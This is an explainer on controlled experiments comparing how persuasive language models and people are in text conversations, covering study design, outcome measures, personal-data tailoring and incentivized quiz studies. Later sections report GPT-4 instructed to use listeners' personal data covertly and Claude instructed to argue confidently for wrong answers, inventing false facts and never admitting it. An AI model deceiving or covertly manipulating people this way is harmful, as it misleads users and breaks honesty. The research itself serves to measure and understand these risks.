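# Controlled experiments comparing how well language models and people persuade in conversation

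## How do researchers measure whether a model or a person is more persuasive?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage and are then trained further to hold conversations. They can also argue for a policy, a charity or a quiz answer, so researchers have asked whether they change people's minds more than another person would. Since 2023, researchers have studied this with randomized experiments in which a participant, the listener, has a text conversation with a persuader, either a model or a live person. The researchers record the listener's view before and after the conversation.

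Whether the model or the person proves more persuasive depends partly on how researchers measure persuasion and what conditions they set for each. Earlier, looser comparisons of machines with people show why.

### Early comparisons

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's Project Debater, the first fully autonomous debating system. Unlike current chatbots, it used separate modules to search some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, match the opponent's speech against a list of likely arguments, and assemble the replies into speeches using templates. In February 2019 the system debated Harish Natarajan, a former European university debating champion, on whether the state should subsidize preschool. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes would win.

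That rule favoured Natarajan, because 79% of the audience already supported subsidies, Project Debater's side, before the debate, and 13% opposed them. Project Debater could therefore win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over 87%. For a broader test, Slonim and colleagues asked 15 crowd workers to read each opening speech on 78 debate topics, without knowing its origin, and say whether it was good. Project Debater scored well above the other automatic systems but significantly below expert human debaters, and the paper concludes that in debate "humans still prevail". However, these ratings measure the quality of a speech, and a reader can admire a speech without changing their mind about the issue.

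Research on donations came closer to measuring persuasion itself. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected 1,017 conversations on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each, one worker tried to persuade another to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children, and 54% of the listeners gave something. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, then used these conversations to build a chatbot. It followed a fixed agenda of appeals, and for most of them it reused sentences the human persuaders had typed. In an experiment on name labels and opening questions, the chatbot talked to 790 workers, and 45% of them gave.

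The 54 to 45 result in people's favor doesn't establish that people are more persuasive, because the two groups of listeners came from different studies, run at different times, and were not randomly assigned. Shi and colleagues paid $2 for the task, whereas the whole reward in a conversation printed by Wang and colleagues is $0.30. Shi and colleagues also removed participants who typed fewer than 50 words. Any of these differences could account for the nine-point gap. Neither study included a group that heard no appeal, so nobody knows how many listeners would have given anyway.

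Later models have improved on these early results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that current models were more persuasive than championship debaters and raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

### A typical experiment

The same work by Hackenburg and colleagues is a full example of the now standard design. Researchers usually recruit through Prolific, a company with a panel of people who take part in online research for pay. The researchers set criteria, such as being an adult in a particular country and fluent in English, and panel members who meet them can sign up. Hackenburg and colleagues paid listeners about £12 an hour. Panel members are easy to recruit and fairly attentive, but they are not a cross-section of the public, and they know they are in a study.

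Each listener first rates a statement, in this case one of ten positions on British policy, and the rating is the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. When the listener arrives, a program randomly assigns them to a model, a human persuader or a comparison group. The main logistical difficulty of such research is that the human persuaders have to be online at the same time as the listeners. Hackenburg and colleagues opened their platform for four hours at a time so that enough people would be online at once. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which listeners debated either the model GPT-4 or another person. Every five minutes, the researchers paired off everyone who had finished the opening survey.

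The conversations are text chats of limited length. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed between two and ten turns, each made up of one message from the listener and one reply. The conversations about policy lasted a median of six turns and 14 minutes. Salvi and colleagues set a stricter timetable based on competitive debating, with four minutes for opening arguments, three for rebuttal and three for conclusions.

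A human persuader may secretly ask a chatbot for help, in which case the experiment compares one model with another. This was rarely a problem before 2023. To guard against it, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting. Salvi and colleagues banned AI tools, read every debate, and excluded 20 that showed signs of machine-written or plagiarized text.

After the chat, the listener rates the statement again and usually answers some questions about the partner. The session ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain the purpose of the study. In their debriefing, Salvi and colleagues told each participant whether the opponent had been a person or GPT-4.

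### What the design rules out

Random assignment is the most important part of this procedure. If listeners could choose their partner, those who picked the model might be younger, more trusting of technology or less attached to their opinions than those who picked a person, and they might change their minds more for that reason alone. Random assignment spreads these traits evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so a difference in the outcome is probably due to the persuader.

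Listeners who leave early can bias the comparison. In Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of matched listeners left before giving a final answer, and in two of the experiments fewer left conversations with a model than conversations with a human persuader. If the listeners who left human persuaders were the ones least impressed by them, those who remained would make the human side look more persuasive than it was. The opposite pattern is just as conceivable. The researchers therefore computed Lee bounds, a method that trims the group with less dropout under the most and the least favourable assumptions about who left. The model's lead stayed above zero under both assumptions.

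A listener's second rating can also differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Some listeners guess what the researchers hope to see, and others give a careless, extreme answer at the start and a more moderate one later. Researchers account for these changes by adding an active control, a comparison group that has the same kind of conversation on a neutral topic, with no attempt to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues' control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the shift in listeners' answers relative to this group, which excludes changes that come merely from taking part.

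Researchers need a control group to compare two persuaders' effects as a ratio, but not to measure the difference between them. In a made-up example, ratings on a 0–100 scale rise by 14 points after talking to a model, by 8 after talking to a person and by 2 in the control group. Subtracting the control group's rise gives effects of 12 and 6 percentage points (pp), where one pp is one unit on the scale. The difference is 6 pp with or without the subtraction, but the ratio is 2 with it and 1.75 without it. A claim that a model is "twice as persuasive" therefore needs a good control group. Using a chatbot as the neutral partner in the control group is a small imperfection, because the conversations with human persuaders then differ from the control in the kind of partner as well as the topic.

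A control group can't replace human persuaders. An experiment that compares a model with a neutral chat can show that the model changes minds, and by how much, but not whether a person would have changed more minds with the same listeners, topic and time limit. Taking the human figure from an older study raises the same problems as it did with the donation chatbots.

Most of these experiments also rely on preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Without it, researchers can try several outcomes, subgroups and rules for excluding participants, then report the combination that gives the most striking result, perhaps without noticing. A public plan lets readers see what changed. Salvi and colleagues planned nine conditions and said they would add a further set, in which human debaters received personal data about their opponents,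 only if resources allowed. They ran that set in full, described the study as having twelve conditions, and also reported the original nine-condition analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered all four of their experiments and state that they did not preregister the follow-up survey they sent out months later. An analysis outside the plan can still be right, but it deserves less confidence until someone replicates the result.

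### Three outcome measures

The experiments measure persuasion in different ways. Hackenburg and colleagues report the shift on a 0–100 scale relative to the control group, in percentage points. Their statistical model compares the final ratings of listeners who began at the same level and discussed the same issue. It also accounts for the same human persuader holding many conversations, since those conversations are not independent evidence of how persuasive people are in general.

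Salvi and colleagues asked listeners to rate their agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging these ratings can mislead, because the distance from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the distance from "neutral" to "agree", so they used odds instead. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For each step of the scale, their statistical model estimates the odds that a listener ends above that step, given where the listener started. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another, and a value of 1 means no difference.

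Researchers can count successful persuasion more directly with a quiz. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave listeners ten questions with two possible answers each, while a persuader argued for one answer to each question. The compliance rate is the share of questions on which the listener gives the answer the persuader argued for.

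An invented example shows how much the results of these measures can differ. A model and a human persuader each talk to ten listeners about the same proposal, which all twenty initially rate at 40 out of 100. After talking to the model, four listeners rate it at 65, four at 55, and two stay at 40. After talking to the human, four rate it at 90 and six stay at 40. A control group that also started at 40 ends at 42. The odds are calculated from a five-point scale in steps of 20, so 40 becomes 2, 55 becomes 3, 65 becomes 4 and 90 becomes 5. Compliance is measured by a final vote, in which listeners above 50 vote yes and the rest vote no.

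| Measure (invented data) | Model | Human persuader | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift against control | 56 − 42 = 14 pp | 60 − 42 = 18 pp | Human, by 4 pp |
| Odds of ending at 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 (0.67) | 4 to 6 (0.67) | Neither: odds ratio of 1 |
| Compliance rate | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | Model, by 40 points |

The conversations are identical in every row. The human persuader does better on the average because a few people moved a long way. The model does better in a vote, where a listener who moves from 40 to 55 counts as much as one who moves from 40 to 90. The odds depend on the cutoff. If a 3 also counts, the model's odds become 8 to 2 and the odds ratio rises from 1 to 6 in its favour. Salvi and colleagues use every step of their scale at once, so their figure doesn't depend on a single cutoff, but it cannot be converted into percentage points without the full set of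 answers.

Measures rarely disagree this sharply in real data, but the size of a result on one is a poor guide to its size on another. Salvi and colleagues report that one version of GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with human opponents. That is an odds ratio of about 1.8, and it does not mean that 81% more listeners changed their minds. An odds ratio of 1.8 raises a probability of 50% to 64%, but a probability of 10% only to 17%.

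Compliance rates can mislead in a different way, because they include listeners who would have given the answer the persuader argued for anyway. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. A persuader with no influence would therefore score around 70% when arguing for correct answers and around 30% when arguing for wrong ones. Researchers can compare compliance rates with this group's answers to see what persuasion added, but the group is not an active control because its members talked to no one.

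Careful papers report a 95% confidence interval for whichever measure they use. This is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If the interval includes 0 for a difference in percentage points, or 1 for an odds ratio, researchers can't conclude from the data whether the model or the person is more persuasive.

### Choices that can decide the winner

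Even when researchers agree on a measure, they have to decide which people to compare the model with. Salvi and colleagues paired listeners with whichever other Prolific participants were waiting at the time. Hackenburg and colleagues started with a similar group, then added professional canvassers, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and competitive debaters, whom they tested both before and after coaching. Outperforming a random participant is a weak test of a model, though arguably a relevant one, since most online arguments are between amateurs.

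Pay can affect the comparison because people may put in less effort if a good argument earns them no more than a poor one, whereas a model's output doesn't get worse without a bonus. Salvi and colleagues paid participants a flat sum of about $3. Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated people are a weak benchmark and can make a model's advantage look larger than it is, so they paid human persuaders for success. They also paid listeners for correct answers, which gave them a reason to resist bad arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues offered their selected and expert persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

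Studies also differ in how much they let each side write. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to produce only one or two sentences per stage, and the human debaters wrote more than it did. Hackenburg and colleagues set no such limit in their main comparison, where the models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Holding length and speed equal comes closer to testing skill with words, whereas leaving them unrestricted shows what a listener would face from a model in actual use. The ban on pasting, which keeps machine-written text out of the human side, can also put people at a disadvantage because it prevents well-prepared debaters from inserting ready answers.

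The listener's task can affect how much persuasion a study measures. In most designs the listener simply converses, and may object, agree or ask questions. Salvi and colleagues instead had both parties debate, and randomly assigned each listener a side regardless of their own views. They counted movement towards the opponent's side as persuasion. But a person who spends ten minutes defending a position may talk themselves into it, and in most of the study's conditions listeners' opinions tended to shift towards the side they had been told to argue. A persuader in such a debate has to overcome this tendency, so it would be unwise to compare the resulting shift with one from an ordinary conversation.

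Finally, researchers decide what to tell listeners about their partner. They usually choose a single-blind design, in which they don't tell listeners whether they are talking to a person or a model, so that opinions about machines do not affect the result. Listeners can still work it out, however. When Salvi and colleagues asked afterwards, about three in four of the people who had debated GPT-4 correctly identified it as a model. Liu and colleagues told listeners at the outset that their partner might be either. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell their listeners, and did not ask them to guess either, because most of them took part in several conversations and the question could have made them suspicious in the next one.

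## Does personal information about the listener make a model more persuasive than a person?

Researchers also have to decide what the persuader knows about the listener. In these experiments, personalization means giving the persuader facts about the listener, such as age or party, to tailor arguments with. Campaigns and advertisers have long done something similar, called microtargeting, but profiling people and writing a separate message for each of them takes a lot of work. A language model can do the writing at almost no cost. It is less certain that tailored arguments work better. Tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same argument, and researchers disagree about how much they do.

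The main evidence that personal information makes a model more persuasive than a person comes from debates that Salvi and colleagues ran between December 2023 and April 2024. The results appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025.

### The GPT-4 debates

The experiment varied whether a participant debated GPT-4 or another person, whether the opponent received six facts about the participant, and which of three groups the topic came from. This 2 × 2 × 3 design gives twelve conditions with 50 debates each. The 600 debates involved 900 people because half of the debates were between two participants.

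The six facts were gender, age, ethnicity, education level, employment status and political affiliation, all taken from the opening survey. When two people debated with personal data, only one of them saw the other's answers. From these debates, the analysis includes only the person whose answers were seen, because that person was in the same position as someone debating GPT-4 when it had their personal data.

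To choose topics, Salvi and colleagues started with 60 propositions about American politics and society and asked 60 US residents how much they agreed with each, how much they knew about it and how debatable it was. They dropped the 10 propositions with the most one-sided answers and the 20 least debatable. They then sorted the remaining 30 into three groups of 10 by how strong the residents' opinions were.

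Participants rated the proposition before they knew which side they would argue, and again after the opening, rebuttal and conclusion. In the personalized condition, GPT-4's instructions listed the six facts and told it to use them "astutely" to persuade this particular opponent. The instructions marked political orientation as important and told GPT-4 not to mention any of the traits or reveal that it knew them.

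The table compares each kind of opponent with a person who had no personal data. Its last column gives the P value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if no real difference existed. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the P value is below 0.05.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of greater agreement | 95% CI | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
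| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only personalized GPT-4 differed significantly from an ordinary human opponent. The article also reports that when the two were not equally persuasive, personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This restates the 81.2% rise in odds. That rise is an odds ratio of 1.812, and odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / (1 + 1.812), or 64.4%. The same conversion gives a confidence interval of 55.8% to 72.3%.

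The 64.4% figure excludes ties, which can be common. In an invented example, 30% of the listeners who debate a person end above a certain point on the scale, so their odds are 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78 for the listeners who debate personalized GPT-4, so about 43.7% of them end above that point. When listeners are paired at random, one from each group, only GPT-4's listener ends above the point in 30.6% of pairs, and only the person's listener does in 16.9%. The other 52.5% are ties, in which both listeners or neither end above the point. GPT-4 therefore wins 30.6% of all pairs, which is 64.4% of the pairs that have a winner.

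Later papers often omit this qualification. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes GPT-4 as more persuasive than people in roughly two-thirds of trials. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a 64.4% "success rate" for GPT-4 and calls personalization a decisive factor. The 64.4% figure supports neither paper's description, because it doesn't count how many listeners GPT-4 persuaded or separate the effect of personal information from the effect of the model.

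### What the data added

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so both the persuader and the access to data differed. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data tests the data's effect directly, and Salvi and colleagues report a P value of 0.04 for that comparison. Dividing one odds ratio by the other (1.812 / 1.219) suggests that the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. But a P value of 0.04 with a ratio of this size implies a confidence interval from barely above 1 to a little above 2, so the benefit could be anything from negligible to a doubling of the odds. A slightly different sample could easily have made the result non-significant.

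The experiment also doesn't establish that GPT-4 needed personal information about the listener to be more persuasive than people. Salvi and colleagues describe GPT-4 without this information as on par with human opponents, but the confidence interval ranges from a small human lead to a model lead nearly as large as the headline result. The experiment was too small to distinguish between these possibilities.

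GPT-4's lead looks even larger when both sides have the data. The same division (1.812 / 0.843) puts its odds at about 2.1 times those of people who saw the same six facts. Salvi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 used the information far more effectively than people did. The result supports this, but the people had a hard task. They had four minutes to read a stranger's profile, think of arguments that might suit it and write an opening statement, the same time given to debaters who had no profile to read. The article lists this among its limitations. A canvasser with years of experience talking to a particular kind of voter might do much better with the same facts.

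The results by topic are weak evidence about whether personalization works against firm convictions. On the topics with the strongest opinions, personalized GPT-4's lead over people was 64.2% and no longer significant (95% CI −14.7% to +216.1%, P = 0.14). That estimate is still large, and it is imprecise because each topic group contains only a third of the debates. Salvi and colleagues report a significant effect across all topic groups in their originally planned analysis, which left out the human persuaders who had personal data. The grouping is also a poor guide to conviction. It puts abortion and the death penalty in the low-strength group and school uniforms in the high-strength one, and it corresponded poorly to how strongly the debaters themselves felt.

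On average, every opponent except personalized GPT-4 left listeners more attached to the side they had been told to argue. Part of personalized GPT-4's lead therefore comes from listeners in the other groups moving away from their opponents' positions. Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis of average ratings and found a gap of 0.36 points (95% CI 0.12 to 0.60) between personalized GPT-4 and ordinary human opponents. That is about 9% of the scale's range, which runs from 1 to 5.

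How GPT-4 used the personal data is unclear. Salvi and colleagues analyzed the debates with LIWC-22, a program that counts words in categories such as pronouns and emotion, and scores texts for qualities such as analytical style. GPT-4's arguments scored almost the same with the data as without it. The researchers hypothesize that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised but not its style. LIWC-22 could easily miss such a change, since two arguments for a basic income, one about reducing bureaucracy and the other about reducing poverty, could have identical scores but appeal to different voters. Salvi and colleagues give examples of debates that fit this account, but they call the process "still a very open question".

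Salvi and colleagues assigned sides at random, so many human persuaders had to defend a view they did not hold and may have argued it badly. But the persuaders' initial opinions made no significant difference when added to the statistical model (P = 0.22). When the researchers kept only human persuaders who were arguing for their own view, personalized GPT-4's lead rose to 122.8%. Few debates qualified, so the size of that lead is very uncertain (interval 6.2% to 367.3%, P = 0.03), but the result makes insincere human debaters an unlikely explanation for it. Personalized GPT-4 also kept a lead, of 70.2%, when the researchers accounted for listeners' guesses about whether their opponent was a machine.

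These checks support the claim that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than its human opponents. They don't strengthen the comparison between GPT-4 with and without that information, which still depends on 150 listeners in each group and a P value of 0.04. Stronger evidence for that comparison has to come from other experiments.

### Written messages

Experiments on one-way messages had already produced conflicting results. In 2024 Matz and colleagues reported that a model's messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts tested political microtargeting with a model and found little evidence that it helped. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found a significant advantage for political ads that fit the reader's personality, but small effects on any individual, according to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment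 in Human-AI Interaction* (2025).

Some studies that seem to favour personalization did not isolate its effect. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) mentions an experiment in which personalized conversations with a chatbot raised more for charity than non-personalized conversations on an unrelated topic. The difference in topic alone could explain that result. The evidence was also scarce for a long time. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), only one of the reviewed studies explicitly used personalization.

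Caffier and colleagues ran a cleaner test. In two preregistered experiments, with 658 and 642 American participants, each person read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. The researchers defined 24 demographic groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's own group, and the rest addressed a group with a contrasting profile. For example, a young, left-leaning, non-religious woman might see a post meant for an older, right-leaning, religious man.

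GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments. Personalized posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones in the first experiment, but they did in the second, with an average of 13.7% of the bonus per post against 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The two experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human writers. The first group had academic training in behavioural science, while the second consisted of ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes.

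Caffier and colleagues found no significant difference in either experiment between how much personalization helped the model's appeals for donations and how much it helped the human ones. This is evidence against the idea that models are especially good at using demographic facts. Unlike the people in the debate study, the human writers had no four-minute limit, but these experiments also differed from that study in almost every other respect. For example, readers could not reply, and posts were limited to 280 characters.

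Readers also rated how persuasive each post was. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic posts scored 4.94 on a seven-point scale and its personalized posts scored 4.93, but its posts written for the wrong audience scored 4.55. That lower score shows that the model had adapted its posts to the profiles. A good generic post seems to have suited most readers already, so tailoring it to the right profile could add little.

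### Large-scale conversations

The largest test in dialogue had no human persuaders, but it measured the effect of personal data far more precisely than the GPT-4 debates could. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom about 707 political issues. Participants could exchange up to ten turns with the model, and the average persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Each of the three studies randomly assigned whether the model used personal data.

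The researchers used the data in three ways. In the first study, they added the listener's initial rating and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models further on past conversations, about half of which came with this information plus nine other facts, including age, education, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and how important the listener considered the issue. In the second and third studies, they also used a separate model, which they had trained to predict which reply would be most persuasive, to choose among several candidates. They gave this model the listener's personal data in a random half of the conversations.

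Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared personalized with non-personalized conversations separately for each study, type of model and training method, then averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Personalization added 0.43 percentage points (pp; 95% CI 0.22 to 0.64), about a twentieth of the 8.5 pp persuasive effect without it. No single method in any study added more than 1 pp. The interval excludes zero, so the benefit is probably real, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added 1.59 pp, more than three times as much.

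In the debate study, Salvi and colleagues considered their effect remarkable because they had given GPT-4 so little information and such a simple instruction. They expected personality traits, moral values or better prompts to strengthen it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did not use personality tests, but they supplied more facts, including the listener's reasons for holding the opinion under discussion, and found a much smaller effect.

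### Why the results differ

Chance could account for much of the gap. In the debate study's analysis of average ratings, the confidence interval extends 0.24 points, or 6 pp, on either side of the estimate, so a difference between personalized GPT-4 and ordinary human opponents had to reach about 6 pp to be significant. The threshold for comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data was probably no lower, because that comparison involves fewer listeners. If personal data really add 1 pp or less, an experiment of this size will nearly always fail to detect the benefit, and any significant estimate of it will be at least six times the true benefit. A P value of 0.04 would be typical of such an overestimate, but a moderate real effect would often produce one too.

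The experiments may also have measured different things. In an ordinary conversation, a model without a profile soon learns about its listeners, because they explain what they think and why. In one example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their persuasion to the individual, the other party mentions being a "lab tech", and the model recasts its argument to separate metaphor from reality. In another, the other party complains that protests block traffic, and the model responds by dropping abstract principles and talking about practical effects. When listeners volunteer this much, a list of demographic facts may add little.

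GPT-4 had far fewer such clues in the debates. Participants argued for randomly assigned sides, so what they wrote revealed little about what they believed, and their party affiliation may have been the best information GPT-4 had. It also had only a sentence or two per stage, which left room for one argument rather than several. If this explanation is right, personal data help most when the persuader can neither learn about the listener from the conversation nor make every relevant argument. The explanation fits both sets of results but is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers would need to give the same model the same facts in both formats.

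*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) draws on older research to distinguish three ways of tailoring a message: signalling that it is meant for this person, giving people information about themselves, and matching the content to whatever drives their behaviour. In the debate study, GPT-4 was forbidden to mention the personal information it had, so the result applies only to hidden tailoring. It doesn't show what happens when a persuader tells listeners, in effect, that it remembers them and has their situation in mind.

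*Personalized to Persuade* notes that commercial assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT already let people share their occupation, interests or values, and store memories of users that shape later answers. Months of someone's questions about their health, work and family could reveal far more than six survey answers, and the user might already trust the assistant. None of the experiments above gave a model that kind of record, so the small effect of survey data is weak evidence about the effect of such a record.

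*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) goes beyond information that listeners choose to disclose. It studies a model that adapts to signals from the listener's body without telling them. It measures how persuasive people find the model separately from how far their attitudes move. This distinction matters because, in earlier experiments that the paper reviews, changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations. Personal data could likewise make a conversation more pleasant without making it more persuasive.

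To test whether models use a long record about the listener better than people do, researchers would have to give both the same record and give the people enough time to study it. They would also need far more than 150 listeners per group if the benefit is as small as the largest study suggests.

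## Do models still win when human persuaders are paid for success?

GPT-4's opponents in the debates earned a flat fee, so part of its lead may be due to their lack of effort. Human persuaders in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues could earn a bonus for success.

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (May 2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues concluded that AI was already more persuasive than people who could earn money by persuading. The same team later revised the paper, with Liu as first author, adding an experiment with a second model and making the claim more cautious. They now conclude that a model's advantage depends on the model, whether it argues for a true or a false answer, and how long the interaction has lasted.

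### How the quiz worked

The main experiment had 1,242 participants from the United States. About 350 acted as persuaders, and a similar number took the quiz while chatting with a persuader. Another 350 or so took it while chatting with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 took it alone.

Everyone received £5 for about half an hour. The 50 most persuasive human persuaders each received another £10, as did the 50 most accurate listeners and the 25 most accurate people in the solo group. The listeners' bonus matters as much as the persuaders', because listeners who lose nothing by answering wrongly might accept any suggestion to finish sooner.

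Each listener's ten questions came from a pool of 54. A third were true-or-false statements about general knowledge. Another third offered a choice between a real answer and an invented one, such as whether the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila or the non-existent Port Alba. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks than it was that day.

For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The persuader also saw which answer was right or, for forecasts, how the figure being forecast had moved over the previous two weeks. Listeners knew that their partner might mislead them, but not on which questions. They had up to three minutes for each question and had to spend at least two of them in the chat.

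Claude's instructions were to write briefly and casually, with occasional typos, and never to admit that it was arguing for a wrong answer. They described the task as a game in which the listener had agreed to be lied to. In one conversation, Claude had to convince a listener that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*. It claimed that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*, that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, and that it remembered this from a history of science class. A human persuader with the same task said that Darwin's ship was the *Terrier*, named after the boat builder's favourite breed of dog.

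### Right and wrong answers

Claude had a higher compliance rate than the human persuaders in both directions. Overall, listeners gave the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with humans, a difference of 7.6 percentage points (95% CI 4.7 to 10.6). The table shows each direction separately, along with the share of answers that were correct.

| Persuader and direction | Compliance rate | Correct answers | Change from solo group |
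|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, for the right answer | 88.6% | 82.4% | +12.2 pp |
| Human, for the right answer | 85.1% | 78.0% | +7.8 pp |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 55.1% | −15.1 pp |
| Human, for the wrong answer | 35.4% | 62.4% | −7.8 pp |
| No persuader (solo group) | – | 70.2% | – |

Compliance was 3.5 percentage points higher with Claude than with human persuaders for right answers (95% CI 0.8 to 6.1) and 10.3 points higher for wrong ones (95% CI 5.9 to 14.8). Claude's listeners still rejected its wrong answers more often than they accepted them.

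These compliance rates overstate the effect of truthful persuasion because they include answers people would have gotten right on their own, which is roughly 70 in every 100. Claude raised the number of correct answers to 82, and human persuaders raised it to 78. Claude's compliance rate of nearly 89% therefore corresponds to a gain of about 12 correct answers in every 100.

Compliance rates also understate the difference between the two persuaders. Rates of 88.6% and 85.1% look almost equal because both consist mostly of answers that listeners would have given anyway. Compared with the solo group, accuracy was 12.2 pp higher with Claude and 7.8 pp higher with human persuaders, so Claude's effect was more than 50% larger. When the persuaders argued for wrong answers, Claude's effect was nearly twice as large as that of people.

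The solo group is an imperfect baseline, because its members could move on after 20 seconds, and extra time to think may improve answers without any persuasion. Comparing the effects of arguing for right and wrong answers within each kind of persuader avoids this problem. Listeners were correct 27.3 pp more often when Claude argued for the right answer than for the wrong one, while the difference for human persuaders was 15.6 pp. On this measure, Claude influenced answers about 1.75 times as much as people did.

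In the table, listeners complied with Claude's truthful arguments 88.6% of the time but answered correctly only 82.4% of the time. The rates differ because of the forecasts, whose right answers nobody knew when the experiment took place. Liu and colleagues counted a listener as complying with truthful persuasion on a forecast if the answer followed the recent trend, and later judged accuracy by what actually happened. Four of the 18 forecasts went against the trend, so a listener could comply and still be wrong.

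Excluding the forecasts, Claude's compliance rate for right answers was 94.0%, which by definition is also the share of those answers that were correct. Forecasts made up about a third of the quiz, so its compliance rate on them works out to roughly 78%, and the share of correct answers to only about 59%.

This way of scoring forecasts also assumes that a persuader told to argue for the "correct" answer always argued for the trend, but Claude was told to treat whichever outcome it thought most likely as correct. Liu and colleagues therefore had a model read the conversations and classify which direction each persuader had argued in. Using these classifications, Claude's overall lead rose slightly, to 8.8 pp. Leaving out the forecasts gave a lead of 7.8 pp, so the main result does not depend on how they were scored.

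### Was Claude especially good at deception?

Claude had less room to lead when the answers were right, because most listeners needed no persuading. On 12 of the 54 questions, more than 90% of the solo group answered correctly. Claude's larger lead for wrong answers therefore doesn't necessarily show a particular talent for deception.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison without those 12 questions. Claude's lead in persuading people toward wrong answers stayed at almost 10 percentage points, but its lead for right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.11). The drop is surprising because removing the easiest questions should have left more room for a difference.

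In a more detailed analysis of the remaining 42 questions, which took account of how hard each one was, Claude's odds of success were an estimated 1.54 times the human persuaders' for right answers and 1.64 times for wrong ones. Both results were significant. The two ratios are so close that they give little reason to think Claude was especially good at deception. However, the researchers added this analysis at a reviewer's suggestion, whereas they had preregistered the simpler check, so the evidence that Claude argued better than people is stronger for wrong answers than for right ones.

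Schoenegger and colleagues point out that Claude's deceptions lowered listeners' earnings as well as their accuracy. Claude's listeners were the most confident in their answers, averaging 78.9%, compared with 75.3% for those who talked to a person and 66.5% for the solo group. Yet across truthful and deceptive persuasion combined, they got about 69% of their answers right, slightly less than people working alone.

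### A shrinking lead

On the first question, Claude's compliance rate was about 13 percentage points higher than the human persuaders'. This lead shrank by about 1 point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth, while the human persuaders' rate hardly changed. An experiment with only one conversation per listener, like the GPT-4 debates, would not have shown the decline in Claude's lead.

Deceptive arguments are one possible explanation. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so listeners had several chances to catch it in a falsehood. Liu and colleagues found that Claude hedged less than people did, and they suggest that a confident style may backfire when listeners know the answer is wrong. A listener who catches a confident falsehood has good reason to doubt the next confident claim, even if it is true, and would lose less trust in a person who had sounded less certain.

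Claude's writing was also more repetitive. The researchers had a newer Claude model count repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical devices in the chats, which found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for human persuaders. Listeners may have become used to Claude's style, or the novelty of a fluent and confident partner may have worn off.

Claude's lead is less likely to have shrunk just because listeners realized they were talking to a machine. About half of the people with a human persuader wrongly thought their partner was an AI, and their compliance with wrong answers did not fall significantly over the quiz. But this group had only 161 people, so the analysis could have missed a modest decline.

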